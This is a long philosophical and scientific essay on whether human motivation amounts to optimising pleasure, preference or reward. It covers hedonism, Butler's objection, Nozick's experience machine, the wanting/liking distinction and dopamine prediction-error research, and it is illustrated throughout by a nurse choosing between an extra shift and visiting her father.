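# Reward, preference and goal as accounts of human motivation: can optimisation unify them?

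## What it means to say that people optimise

Motivation is whatever moves a person to act. Psychologists and neuroscientists mostly write about it in terms of reward, economists in terms of preference and utility, and philosophers in terms of desire, reasons and duty. To optimise is to choose the available option that makes some quantity as large as possible. Since at least Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century, theorists have suspected that people do this, whatever words they use for their motives, but theorists have not agreed on which quantity people maximise. Spurrett (2014), in *Philosophers should be interested in ‘common currency’ claims*, lists pain and pleasure, biological fitness, reward and utility among the serious candidates, and argues that most of them are rivals rather than different names for one thing.

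An example helps to distinguish reward, preference and goal. A hospital offers a nurse an evening shift at double pay. She would like the money, but she turns the shift down because she has promised to visit her father that evening.

A psychologist might say that the nurse has found such visits rewarding in the past and expects this one to be too. An economist would say that she prefers the visit to working the shift and being paid for it. In everyday talk, her goal is to be at her father's that evening. The nurse herself may instead say that she is going because she promised.

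### The words and what they pick out

Reward is a single number, or a brain signal that plays the same role, that measures how good the present moment is and from which an agent learns. The everyday meaning, a prize for good conduct, is misleading here, because double pay is not a reward in the technical sense until something in the nurse registers it as good. The technical sense comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn by trial and error which actions bring reward. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) defines an ideal learner of this kind as one that maximises the expected sum of reward over time, with later reward counting for less. Most of that reward lies in the future, so the learner has to estimate it, using what is called its value function. If the nurse is such a learner, seeing her father's face at the door may be rewarding, but the value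 she attaches to going is what guides her on the ward hours earlier.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that a person ranks one option against another. The nurse can prefer the visit to the shift without thinking either is very good. Hausman's *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2024) argues that preferences in economics are also total, meaning that they take into account everything the person considers relevant. On that reading, the nurse's preference already takes the promise into account, so the two do not compete.

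A utility function represents a person's preferences as numbers, with a higher number for the outcome they prefer. If someone prefers the visit to the shift, the visit could have 2 and the shift 1, or 200 and 5, because only the order matters when no risk is involved. Early utilitarians used "utility" to mean pleasure, and people still confuse the two meanings.

A desire is a state of mind that inclines a person to make something the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She will typically make herself a cup, she finds the thought of tea pleasant and the lack of it unpleasant, and she keeps thinking about it. Philosophers dispute which of these effects makes the state a desire, and they have rival theories of every other term here too. The nurse has at least two conflicting desires, one for the money and one to see her father.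 A total preference contains no such conflict, because it is the result she reaches after comparing her options.

A goal is a state of affairs that a person represents and sets out to bring about. The nurse may want the money all evening without ever making it her goal. In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers distinguishes goals from felt, emotional desires and says that many philosophers conflate the two. When she is tired after work, the nurse may feel no desire to make the visit and still have it as her goal.

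An ultimate end is something a person wants for its own sake, not as a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* gives the example of somebody who wants an espresso, believes that the bar on Main Street makes the best one, and therefore wants to go to Main Street. That last desire is instrumental. A chain of instrumental desires has to start with a desire that is not instrumental, or it would go back for ever or round in a circle. The nurse catches a bus to get to her father's, and she may want to get there for his company, for his good, or to avoid spending the evening feeling guilty. She may also simply want to keep her word, with no further desire behind it. The encyclopedia's entry allows for this last possibility, since it says that a desire to do one's moral duty may be ultimate, and that such a desire is neither self-interested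 nor a desire for anybody's well-being. Watching her get on the bus would not be enough to tell which of these motives she had.

### A pattern in choices or a process in the head

The claim that a person optimises can be descriptive or mechanistic. Descriptive optimisation means that the person's choices maximise some function, whatever goes on in her head. Mechanistic optimisation means that some process in the person computes a quantity and selects actions to increase it. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, makes a similar distinction between utilities as psychologically real and utilities as mere representations of preference, and observes that philosophers tend to read them the first way and economists the second.

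An animal can behave as if it optimises without having a mechanism that does so. The giant sea slug *Pleurobranchaea*, for example, eats almost any animal matter it runs into, including other sea slugs and their eggs, but it does not eat its own eggs while it is laying them. Spurrett recounts that egg-laying releases a hormone which stops the mouth from moving. An observer could describe the slug as correctly weighing a meal against its offspring, but nothing in the slug represents the value of either. An ordinary chess program, by contrast, works out a tree of possible positions, assigns a number to each, and plays the move with the best number, so it optimises in the mechanistic sense even when it plays badly.

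Different evidence bears on each claim. Circular choices are the obvious trouble for the descriptive one. Suppose that the nurse prefers the visit to the shift, the shift to a quiet evening at home, and the quiet evening to the visit. A utility function *u* would then have to satisfy

*u*(visit) > *u*(shift) > *u*(home) > *u*(visit),

which makes the utility of the visit greater than itself. No numbers will do it.

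But a theorist can remove any such circle by describing the outcomes more finely, as Thoma explains in *Decision Theory*. The visit becomes two outcomes, "seeing her father when she could have been earning" and "seeing her father when she could have been resting". Each has its own number, one at the top of the ranking and one at the bottom, so the circle is gone. If theorists can always do this, no choice could ever count against the descriptive claim, and "people maximise something" is true but empty.

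The claim therefore needs a rule for when two outcomes are the same. Thoma reports several. Philip Pettit would distinguish outcomes only where they differ in some quality the agent cares about. John Broome would distinguish them only where it would not be irrational to prefer one to the other. By Pettit's rule, a visit that keeps a promise and a visit that does not are different outcomes for the nurse. Two visits that differ only in what else was on offer that evening are probably the same, although a daughter might care that she gave something up to visit. Even with a rule settled, researchers disagree about how much consistency to demand. Spurrett points out that most economists count a person as inconsistent if her ranking flips as a small reward comes close, while a behavioural psychologist who can predict the flip will call her choices orderly.

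The slug shows that orderly choices do not establish the mechanistic claim. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* says that a person's preferences could satisfy all the theory's axioms and still have little to do with her actual beliefs and desires. It adds that the best explanation of such preferences would nonetheless seem to be that the numbers reflect something real. This inference is a reasonable starting guess, but examining the mechanism could overturn it.

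The mechanistic claim would be false if people acted without first assigning values to their options, or if several systems in the brain each used their own scale, with no way to convert between them. Critics say that both happen. *The Case for Value as a Common Currency in Decision-Making* responds to their objections and defends a refined version of the claim that the mind compares options of different kinds on a single scale, which researchers call a common currency. Inconsistent choices count less against the mechanistic claim than one might expect, because a person who makes random errors in calculating values is still calculating them. But if the nurse turns down the shift as soon as she hears which evening it is, without comparing her options, the mechanistic claim is false of her on that occasion, even if a year of her choices fits a utility function perfectly.

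### What a person aims at and how she keeps score

The word "goal" is also ambiguous within the mechanism that produces behaviour. It can mean a target state, which is the state an agent tries to reach, or a success metric, which is the quantity by which the agent judges how well it is doing. For somebody eating an ice cream, the target state is eating the ice cream, and the success metric is the value that a biological reward signal conveys as she eats it. She does not set out to obtain the signal, and may never have heard of reward signals, but it helps to explain how she came to want ice cream and why she would gradually lose interest if the next few were a disappointment.

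This distinction is different from the one between means and ultimate ends. Catching the bus and sitting down with her father are both target states for the nurse, one as a means and the other perhaps as an end. The success metric is part of the explanation of how she came to have these target states, not a further end that they serve. So although reward taught her to value the visits, it does not follow that she visits in order to get reward.

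One argument that people have a success metric as well as target states is that they never stop learning. The nurse has to act on what she now thinks best, but she also has to find out now and then whether something else would be better. It is hard to see how she could balance the two without some measure of how well things are going. Economists can usually ignore this problem because they take preferences as given, and use utility both to rank the states a person wants and to measure her success in getting them. This does no harm when they are predicting what she buys, but it doesn't explain how she came to want it.

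Whether reward can be the success metric is a harder question than the ice cream example suggests, because of what de Font-Reaulx calls the puzzle of reward. Reward has to be simple enough for an inborn signal to carry if people are to learn from it, but if it is also what they ultimately optimise, it has to be able to explain why they pursue science, love others and raise children. De Font-Reaulx answers that the signal is only evidence of value, much as the pattern of light on the retina is evidence of distance.

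### Selection, learning and choice

If something in human behaviour is optimised, some process must optimise it, and natural selection, learning and choice are all candidates. Natural selection works over generations, as heritable traits that lead to more surviving descendants become more common. Learning works over a lifetime, as a person comes to repeat what has turned out well. Choice works in the moment, as a person compares the available options and takes one. Selection may help explain why children become attached to parents at all, and years of visits have taught the nurse what an evening with her father is like, but she still has to choose what to do this particular evening.

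In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) describes how each process could have grown out of the one before. An animal that relied on natural selection to correct its mistakes would die of them, so selection has favoured animals with inner stand-ins for fitness, which Heylighen, following the psychologist Donald Campbell, calls vicarious selectors. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Reinforcement learning is a faster version of the same trial and error, within one lifetime. Humans can also imagine outcomes they have never experienced and adopt one as a goal.

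A stand-in can differ from what it stands in for, as in the familiar example of sweet food. The LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* suggests that if human taste buds maximised fitness, someone who had eaten plenty of energy but hardly any vitamins or minerals would start to crave lettuce and lose their taste for cheeseburgers. That does not happen. Laboratory animals will even work for sweeteners that contain no nourishment. Spurrett notes that psychologists recognised decades ago that this was an obstacle to equating reward with evolutionary interest.

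People who use contraception seek out sex while taking care not to reproduce. UN News' *Around 224 million women still don't access family planning* (2025) reports that the number of people using modern methods has doubled since 1990. UN DESA, the United Nations' department for economic and social affairs, puts the world average at slightly more than two children per woman, and two thirds of humanity live in places where the average is below two. Small families alone would not prove much, because limiting the number of young can increase reproductive success. Many birds lay clutches close to the size that maximises the parents' lifetime reproductive success, since better-fed young generally do better. But that explanation is hard to apply to a couple who have the food, medicine and money to bring up four children and stop at one because they like their life as it is.

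Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argue in *The Past Explains the Present* that organisms are "adaptation-executers rather than fitness-maximizers". Past selection shaped their adaptations. Except by chance, their behaviour is still adaptive only where the present resembles the past in the ways that mattered. Reliable contraception is far too recent to have been part of that past.

An evolutionary explanation of behaviour therefore does not establish anyone's motive. Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson argue, according to the encyclopedia's entry on altruism, that natural selection might well produce parents who want their children's welfare for its own sake, because such parents leave more descendants. Even a complete evolutionary explanation of why daughters love their fathers would not show that the nurse is visiting hers for the sake of her genes.

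Selection also need not have replaced fitness with some other single quantity. Heylighen argues that the stand-ins for fitness never add up to a one-dimensional utility, because they act locally, on different aspects of a problem and over different stretches of time. In *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, Walasek and Brown similarly propose that people making everyday decisions can compare options only by reference to a particular value, which may depend on their goals or current state, and that no universal scale underlies these values. The nurse could then rank the visit above the shift as a way of being a good daughter and below it as a way of paying the rent, with no third scale for deciding between them.

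### A question that evidence can answer

The question "Do people optimise?" is too vague to test. To make it testable, we have to name a quantity and specify whether it is meant to fit the pattern of a person's choices or to exist in the process that produces them. We also have to specify whether selection, learning or choice increases it. The quantity must stay the same across different kinds of decision, because one scale for wages and another for family would be two quantities, even if each worked well.

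Promises are probably the hardest case. If the nurse's promise to visit her father is one weight among others, she should cancel if the shift pays enough. If the promise rules out the shift altogether, no rate of pay should change her mind, although a heavy enough weight would produce much the same behaviour. Do people maximise one quantity, either in their choices or through some mental process, and does it account for the nurse visiting her father because she said she would?

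## The view that people pursue pleasure

Pleasure is the obvious first candidate for the one quantity that people maximise. Jeremy Bentham opened *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) by placing mankind under "two sovereign masters, pain, and pleasure". In his terms, the nurse visits her father because she expects to enjoy the evening, or to feel wretched if she breaks her promise. She would take the shift instead if she thought the money would bring her more pleasure overall.

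The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* points out that Bentham was making two claims. Ethical hedonism holds that only pleasure is good and only pain is bad. Psychological hedonism, the only one that matters here, holds that only pleasure and pain move people to act. Neither claim implies the other. Someone could believe that people only ever seek pleasure and think it a pity, or believe that only pleasure is worth having and complain that people chase money instead.

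### What the hedonist has to show

In its strongest form, psychological hedonism holds that the only thing a person wants for its own sake is her own pleasure, which includes relief from pain. On this view, she wants other things, such as a new watch or a friend's recovery, only because she believes they will bring her pleasure.

A hedonist of this kind is also an egoist, someone who thinks that all of a person's ultimate ends concern her own good. But an egoist can hold that people want power or health for its own sake, whether or not they enjoy having it. In *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, Garson (2016) considers hedonism the most plausible form of egoism, since it is hard to see why anyone would want power without expecting to enjoy it.

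If people maximise pleasure, all pleasures should share some one quality, in varying amounts. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick looked for a feeling common to all his pleasures and could not find one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005) doesn't treat this as decisive, because introspection is unreliable and scrutinising a pleasure may dampen it.

The modern argument for hedonism relies less on introspection and more on how people choose. In *Peter Carruthers's "Human Motives"*, a short account of his book, Carruthers (2024) gives the example of deciding whether the honey in a hive is worth the stings. A person has to weigh a taste against a pain, and pleasure and displeasure seem to provide a common scale. If feelings settle every choice, it seems to follow that people always act for the sake of feelings. On this view, someone who saves a life does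 it to feel good afterwards, or to avoid feeling bad for having stood by. Carruthers accepts that feelings settle choices but denies that people therefore act for the sake of them.

Hedonism faces many apparent counterexamples, such as a soldier who chooses a painful death to save her comrades. Hedonists usually respond that she may have believed in a joyful afterlife, or wanted a brief moment of pleasure from her heroic sacrifice. But they can reinterpret any case this way, so nothing could count against their claim. The same problem arises when someone redescribes outcomes to get rid of circular preferences. To make a claim about the world, a hedonist has to give evidence that the soldier really had such a thought.

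### Butler's objection

The best-known argument against psychological hedonism appears in a sermon that Joseph Butler, an English clergyman and later a bishop, published in 1729. Butler asked why people enjoy eating food more than swallowing a stone. His answer was that they have an appetite for food and none for stones. Tilley (2018), in *Butler’s Stone*, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

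1. Some things give us pleasure only because we already wanted them and then got them.
2. Therefore, we sometimes want things themselves, and not just the pleasure they bring.

Butler's premise is plausible for at least some pleasures. The nurse would hardly be glad she had kept her promise if she had not cared about keeping it. The premise does not have to cover every pleasure, since a cool breeze can be pleasant to somebody who was not hoping for one.

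But Butler's conclusion doesn't follow, because his premises are about what people want, while hedonism is about why they want it (Sober 1992). Someone can expect pleasure from a thing before desiring it, even if the pleasure itself comes only after the desire. Suppose a man with no interest in birds hears from a friend that birdwatching has made her happy. He takes it up because he expects it to make him happy too, and by spring he badly wants to see a particular warbler. His pleasure when he sees it depends on his having wanted to see it, as Butler said, but he came to want it because he expected pleasure.

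The Scottish jurist Lord Kames tried to close this gap in 1751. He argued that if a kind deed will gratify me only if I want to do it, then I have no prospect of gratification until I want to do it, so that prospect cannot have caused my desire. Tilley replies that people can expect pleasure from something before they want it, because somebody they trust has recommended it or it resembles things they have enjoyed. The birdwatcher had this kind of evidence.

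Tilley does find a use for Butler's premise. Many people notice that getting what they want feels good and conclude that they must have wanted the good feeling. If the premise is true, it may instead feel good because they got what they wanted. This leaves hedonism possible but removes what is probably the most common reason for believing it.

### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's thought experiment tests this view more directly, by asking people to choose between pleasure and something else. He imagined a machine that could give a person any experiences she liked, such as writing a great poem or loving someone and being loved in return. She would not remember plugging in, so she would think the experiences were real. Nozick asked whether she would plug in for life. In the 1989 version, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, everyone else can use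 a machine too, so the nurse would not have to stay unplugged for her father's sake.

Most people say they would not plug into Nozick's experience machine. When Dan Weijers gave participants Nozick's original 1974 version, 84% refused. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, used a shorter version, which 71% refused. Philosophers mostly cite such answers against the theory that a good life consists in pleasant experience, but the answers also bear on motivation, because we would expect people who wanted only pleasure to plug in.

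It is unclear how much the answers show about whether people pursue pleasure. About a third of the people who refused in Weijers's study had not accepted the terms of the story, for example because they worried that the machine would break down. Others may have refused because they found the thought of plugging in unpleasant, which is a hedonic motive, though a short-sighted one.

Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's question by telling students that their lives so far had been a simulation and asking whether they wanted to unplug. Many chose to stay, although unplugging would have put them in contact with reality. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) attributes refusals of Nozick's machine partly to status quo bias, a preference for one's current situation, and partly to risk aversion. Only 24 students answered each version. Unplugging also meant giving up everyone they knew, and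 later experiments suggest that this made the bias look larger than it is.

De Brigard's result weakens Nozick's claim that people value reality, but it does little to support psychological hedonism. Someone who turns down a lifetime of greater pleasure because she is attached to the life she has is not maximising her expected pleasure. The hedonist could reply that she finds the thought of leaving unpleasant now, and that this feeling determines her choice. But then the pleasure that explains her choice is no longer a future pleasure she is trying to obtain.

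### Pleasure in the thought of an option

Carruthers bases his account of motivation on present feelings of this kind. The nurse finds it unpleasant to imagine ringing her father to cancel, and pleasant to imagine sitting down with him or getting her next payslip. In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers explains that the brain's valuation networks receive each imagined outcome as input and respond with some degree of valence, the pleasant or unpleasant side of a feeling. The valence becomes part of how she represents the option, making it attractive or repellent.

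Her brain then combines these values with how likely each outcome is and how much effort it would take. *On Valence* (Carruthers, 2023) claims that people generally choose the option with the highest overall valence, provided that it does not conflict with goals they already have. The nurse does not need a belief about how she will feel at her father's. John Stuart Mill similarly wrote that people can desire a thing only in proportion to how pleasant the *idea* of it is.

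Pleasure determines the nurse's choice, but whether she is pursuing pleasure depends on what pleasure is. The philosopher Carolyn Morillo took it to be a quality of experience that is attractive in itself. If Morillo is right, the quality of an experience draws the nurse to an option, and hedonism follows, as Carruthers accepts in *Human Motives*. Hedonism also follows if valence is an instruction about experience, amounting to "more of this!" or "less of this!", because every decision would then be an attempt to get or avoid some experience.

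Carruthers thinks that pleasure instead represents its object as good, somewhat as vision represents an object as red. The pleasantness of a ripe strawberry's taste presents the strawberry as worth eating. In the same way, the pleasure the nurse feels when she pictures the evening presents the visit as good, and the visit is what she chooses. If her father's comfort or keeping her word can seem good to her in this way, she can want either for its own sake. Carruthers is therefore a pluralist about motives, with room for altruism and duty, although he thinks people compare them on a single scale when they choose.

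His evidence tells mainly against the theory that valence is an instruction. An instruction to act should involve the brain areas that plan movement or maintain goals, but valence depends mostly on other regions. People also stare at gruesome accidents. If their horror were an instruction meaning "less of this!", they should look away, whereas a signal that something bad is happening would naturally hold their attention. These findings count less clearly against Morillo's view, since a quality of experience could also depend on those other regions and attract attention.

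Representing something as good is also different from wanting it for its own sake. Carruthers holds that valence carries information about adaptive value, meaning roughly what promotes the survival and spread of one's genes, although people do not experience it in those terms. Things that merely predict something valuable acquire positive valence through learning. The bus to her father's could therefore feel good to the nurse even if she wanted it only as a means of getting there. Carruthers does show that a common scale of feeling need not make everyone a hedonist, but finding out whether the nurse visits for her father's good still requires evidence about her in particular.

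### Does desire explain pleasure?

Many philosophers think that desire explains pleasure, not the reverse, as the argument so far has assumed. Chris Heathwood proposes that being pleased about something is just wanting it to be true and believing that it is. On his theory, the nurse's pleasure at being with her father consists in wanting to be there and knowing that she is. If so, saying that she pursues pleasure adds very little to saying that she pursues what she wants, and we would still need to explain why she wants it.

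The traditional objection is that people can get what they want and feel nothing. Smithies, in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, imagines Barbara, who is depressed and watching a game she used to enjoy. She wants to keep watching, hoping the enjoyment will come back, and asks the bartender not to change the channel. She has what she wants and knows it, but she is numb. Heathwood could say that only desires with some feeling in them count. Smithies answers that Barbara's desire disposes her to feel pleasure, but her depression is blocking that pleasure. Requiring the pleasure to occur would make the theory trivial.

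Carruthers adds that people are often pleased to finish a tedious job without wanting the job to continue. This is a good objection to defining pleasure as wanting an experience to go on. It is weaker against Heathwood, who can reply that these people are pleased that the job is done, and that they still want it to be done.

Smithies reverses the explanation, arguing that to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when one imagines it, or displeasure when one imagines its absence. In *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, Helena loves Demetrius, who does not love her. She enjoys imagining that he does, and it hurts her that he doesn't. She desires his love, and the pleasure she takes in imagining it is part of what makes it a desire. Like Carruthers's similar account, his view allows people to want things other than pleasure.

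Painkillers are hard for Carruthers to explain, however, because a person with a headache usually wants to get rid of the pain itself, whatever it represents. Kinakin (2026), in *Why representationalists can’t be desire theorists (and vice versa)*, argues that if the feel of an experience consists entirely in what it represents, one can attend only to the thing represented and not to the experience itself. It is then hard to explain how anyone could be moved to end the experience. Kinakin also rules out adding a desire directed at the pain, because that desire would require the direct awareness that this view rules out. Whoever is right about consciousness, people sometimes act to change how they feel. A pluralist can accept that, but still has to explain how they do it.

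### Wanting without liking

All these theories closely link being drawn to something with taking pleasure in it, and for a time neuroscientists did too. Rats stop seeking food when given a drug that blocks dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, and in the early 1980s this suggested that the drug had taken away their pleasure in food. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson then distinguished two processes, neither of which has to be conscious. "Wanting" is the pull that makes an animal approach a reward and work for it, and "liking" is the pleasure reaction when the animal gets it.

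Researchers measure "liking" by observing facial expressions. Humans, other primates and rats react to sweet and bitter tastes with recognisably similar expressions. *"Wanting," "Liking," and Their Relation to Consciousness* (Anselme and Robinson, 2015) reviews experiments in which researchers interfere with animals' brains and then compare these expressions with how hard the animals try to get food.

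| Manipulation | "Wanting" | "Liking" |
|---|---|---|
| Rats with severe damage to their dopamine neurons | They do not approach sweet food and stop eating and drinking | Normal reactions when food is put in their mouths |
| Mice with dopamine levels 170% above normal | Greater effort for sugar in a runway | No increase |
| Electrical stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus in rats | They eat more | More reactions of dislike |

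Mice bred with virtually no dopamine can starve while surrounded by food. Yet if experimenters feed them, they show normal signs of pleasure and still prefer sugar to plain water. This pleasure, or "liking", depends instead on small brain regions called hedonic hotspots, which respond to the brain's own opioids and cannabis-like chemicals (endocannabinoids).

In another experiment, rats learned that a lever signalled a squirt of disgustingly strong salt water, and they came to avoid it. The experimenters then injected them with drugs that mimic salt deficiency. The rats went eagerly to the lever the first time it reappeared, before they had tasted salt in their new state. They could not have been acting on a memory that the salt was pleasant, because it never had been. This counts against the idea that animals simply pursue whatever has given them pleasure. It doesn't refute Carruthers, who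 thinks that valuation takes the state of the body into account and could have made the lever attractive immediately.

Studies of people support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Dopamine levels correlate better with how much people say they want a reward than with how much they say they enjoy it. In a 1992 study, people recovering from addiction could press one button for cocaine and another for salt water. At the lowest dose, they reported no more effect from the cocaine than from the salt water and thought they had tried both equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. Long-term users often crave a drug more over time, even though they enjoy it the same amount or less.

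This does not refute psychological hedonism if the hedonist is talking about *expected* pleasure, since an addict might always expect the next dose to be better than it is. Schroeder (2014) argues in *Psychological Hedonism Refuted by Philosophy and Neuroscience, Working Together* that Berridge's case succeeds only with some added philosophical principles. Garson, citing Berridge himself, reports that there was no well-documented case of a person strongly wanting something while believing it would bring no pleasure at all. The cocaine study comes close, but its participants did not know they had a preference, so it provides little evidence of what they believed.

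The findings cause a different problem for Carruthers, who still argued in *Decision-Making and Goals* (2025) that valence is the common currency of all decision-making. He allows that desires also include an automatic urge, distinct from valence, that leads to action unless something inhibits it. If "wanting" is that urge, then something other than pleasure can move an animal across the cage. If "wanting" is pleasure at the prospect of food, then pleasure does move the animal, but it is a different pleasure from the one that shows on its face when it eats. Either way, no single quantity called pleasure both draws animals to things and measures how much they enjoy them.

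Garson defends a weaker hedonism that might survive this. People may have many kinds of ultimate ends, with pleasure only sustaining them. A monk can want sex all his life without having it because he enjoys imagining it, and a daughter who took no pleasure in her father's company, even in imagining it, would eventually stop wanting to visit. Garson says this view would also be undermined if dopamine, which many researchers regard as a teaching signal, were found to cause both the pleasure and the strengthening of the desire, while the pleasure itself did nothing. Learning would then shape what people want, and pleasure would merely accompany it.

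## The view that people are reward learners

If dopamine is a teaching signal, the usual account of what it teaches comes from reinforcement learning, which gives reward the role that hedonists give to pleasure. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the field's standard textbook, propose the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by an agent's goals and purposes amounts to maximising the total reward it can expect over time. Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers, adds the assumption that human minds work this way at least to some degree. If so, one kind of learning could produce both the nurse's wish to see her father and her wish for double pay.

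### Learning from prediction errors

Temporal-difference learning is a method for improving a value function a little at every step. The learner compares what it expected with what it now has reason to expect:

prediction error = reward received + value of the new situation − value of the old situation

It then multiplies the error by a number called the learning rate and adds the result to the value of the old situation. (Later reward normally counts for less, but over a few seconds the difference is small enough to ignore.)

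Suppose an animal hears a sound and then gets food with a reward value of 1, and no further reward follows. The learning rate is 0.2, and on the fourth trial the experimenter withholds the food.

| Occasion | Value of the sound before | Food | Prediction error | Value of the sound after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.488 |
| 4 | 0.488 | 0 | −0.488 | 0.39 |

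The first meal is a complete surprise, and each later one surprises the animal less. If the meals had continued, the value of the sound would have risen towards 1 and the error would have fallen towards 0. The food would still have been a reward, but the animal would have had nothing more to learn from it.

Value also spreads backwards to earlier cues. Suppose that after the third meal a light comes on just before the sound. When the sound starts, the animal's expected reward rises from 0 to 0.488, although no food has arrived yet. This rise counts as a prediction error and increases the value of the light to about 0.1. Haas compares this to a weather forecaster who gives a 90% chance of rain for Saturday on Monday, then lowers it to 60% on Tuesday. She can learn that her Monday forecast was probably too high without waiting for Saturday.

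The same process would explain how the nurse comes to value the bus that takes her to her father's, even if she doesn't enjoy the ride.

### Learning with and without a model

The animal in the table stores one number for the sound, with no record of why it has that value. Researchers call this model-free learning. A model-based learner also represents what leads to what, and can work out the value of an action when it needs to. If the nurse's father rings to say he is spending the evening at her brother's, a model-based learner would change her plans at once. A purely model-free learner would take the bus to his empty flat, be disappointed, and value the bus slightly less next time.

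Melnikoff (2025) presents evidence that model-based learning shapes automatic evaluations. Many psychologists have assumed instead that model-free learning produces our automatic reactions and model-based learning our considered ones. They assumed this because model-free learning takes little computation, while model-based learning is accurate.

The dopamine signal doesn't fit the division either. In *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024) taught rats that a cue predicted food, then let them eat until they were full. The cue then triggered less dopamine release, even though the rats had not experienced it with the food since becoming full. A stored number could not have changed that fast. The rats that ran to the salt lever as soon as they needed salt showed the same flexibility in their behaviour.

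### Dopamine and the prediction error

The main evidence that brains use temporal-difference learning comes from recordings of dopamine neurons in monkeys, which Schultz, Dayan and Montague analysed in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997). When a monkey received an unexpected drop of juice, the neurons fired in a short burst. Once the monkey had learned that a signal preceded the juice, the neurons fired at the signal and no longer at the juice. If the juice then did not come, their firing dropped below its usual rate at about the time the juice was due.

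The equation predicts these three results: a positive error for a surprise reward, no error for a fully expected one, and a negative error for a disappointment. Computer scientists had worked out the algorithm before anyone compared it with these neurons, so the match is more impressive than if they had fitted the equation to the data afterwards. In *The Evaluative Mind*, Haas (2023) counts such successful predictions among the main reasons to think that reinforcement learning captures something special about minds like ours.

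Dopamine responses also seem to reflect how much an animal wants a reward, not just its size. *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility* (2014) compares two gambles with the same average reward of 0.65 ml. One gave either 0.5 or 0.8 ml, and the other either 0.1 or 1.2 ml. The researchers entered the animals' dopamine responses to these amounts into a temporal-difference model, which learned a higher value for the riskier gamble. This agreed with the utilities they had inferred from the animals' choices. So at least in this experiment, the animals could have learned the preferences they showed from a reward signal.

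Evidence from people is coarser because brain scans do not distinguish single dopamine neurons. *Reward, motivation and brain imaging in human healthy participants* describes a study in which people worked for money, and activity in dopamine-producing regions correlated with dopamine release. The result shows that the human dopamine system responds to reward, but not that it computes this error.

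### Looking forward or looking back

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, proposed that the error theory has the direction of learning wrong. A temporal-difference learner looks forward from a cue to predict how much reward will follow, whereas they think animals look back from a reward to work out what caused it. These two methods can give different results. Suppose a bell rings ten times, food follows on five of those occasions, and food never comes without the bell. Food then follows the bell only half the time, even though the bell rang before every meal.

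*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* supports the backward-looking theory with experiments on mice. The amount the mice learned from each reward was proportional to the time between rewards, so six rewards in an hour taught them as much as twelve. In the table above, twelve meals would teach the animal much more than six. A defender of prediction errors could let the learning rate grow with the time between rewards, but the equation doesn't explain why it should.

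Qian and colleagues replied with an experiment to distinguish between the theories. They took a cue that predicted a reward and added extra rewards, which weaken the connection between cue and reward. The connection weakened more when the extra rewards came without warning than when they had their own cue. A forward-looking learner should behave like this, because unannounced rewards teach it to expect reward even without the original cue. A backward-looking learner apparently should not show this difference, because both kinds of extra reward reduce the share of rewards that the original cue precedes.

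*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* defends the backward-looking theory by suggesting that the animals may have treated the two cues as one. In that case every reward still followed that cue, and the association would fade more slowly. This is possible, but the question remains open without independent evidence that the animals confused the cues. The dispute matters less for motivation than for neuroscience, because in both theories animals learn by connecting the rest of the world to rewards.

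### Learning without reward

A more serious problem for the reward hypothesis is that dopamine also seems to drive learning that has nothing to do with reward. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) let rats learn that one neutral cue came before another, with no reward for either. Dopamine release correlated with the rats' errors in predicting the neutral cues, just as it later did with their errors in predicting reward.

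Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found a signal that trains animals to repeat their past actions. Mice had to go left or right for a reward, depending on whether the tones they heard were mostly low or mostly high. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps control action, tracked how unexpected the mouse's own movement was. If the brain predicts a left turn with a strength of 0.7 and the mouse turns left, this *action prediction error* is 0.3, whether or not the mouse gets a reward.

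The signal shrank as the mice learned the task and grew again when an unfamiliar noise replaced one of the familiar sounds. Larger or smaller rewards than usual did not significantly change it. When the researchers triggered the signal artificially as a mouse moved to one side, the mouse gradually became more likely to go that way when it heard the same kind of sound. Yet the mice showed no preference for places where they received the stimulation.

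A computer model that learned only from action errors never mastered the task, because it repeated its own random choices. A model that learned only from reward errors mastered it, and one that used both signals learned faster. In mice, switching off cells in the tail of the striatum had little effect early in training, but the effect began to grow consistently once the mice were choosing correctly more than 65% of the time. The mice seem to have learned the behaviour from reward at first and then performed it out of habit.

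This doesn't overturn the work on monkeys, since dopamine in another part of the striatum did behave like a reward prediction error in mice doing the same task. But it limits how much reward can explain. Suppose the nurse's father moves house, and one evening she absent-mindedly takes the bus to his old address. Reward helped to build that habit, but she could take the bus without any process in her having judged the old address the best place to go. Greenstreet and colleagues point out that such habits usually preserve actions that were once worthwhile. They can also last a long time without reward. In other research on the corresponding part of the primate brain, such associations survived for more than 100 days.

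### Desire as what the brain treats as a reward

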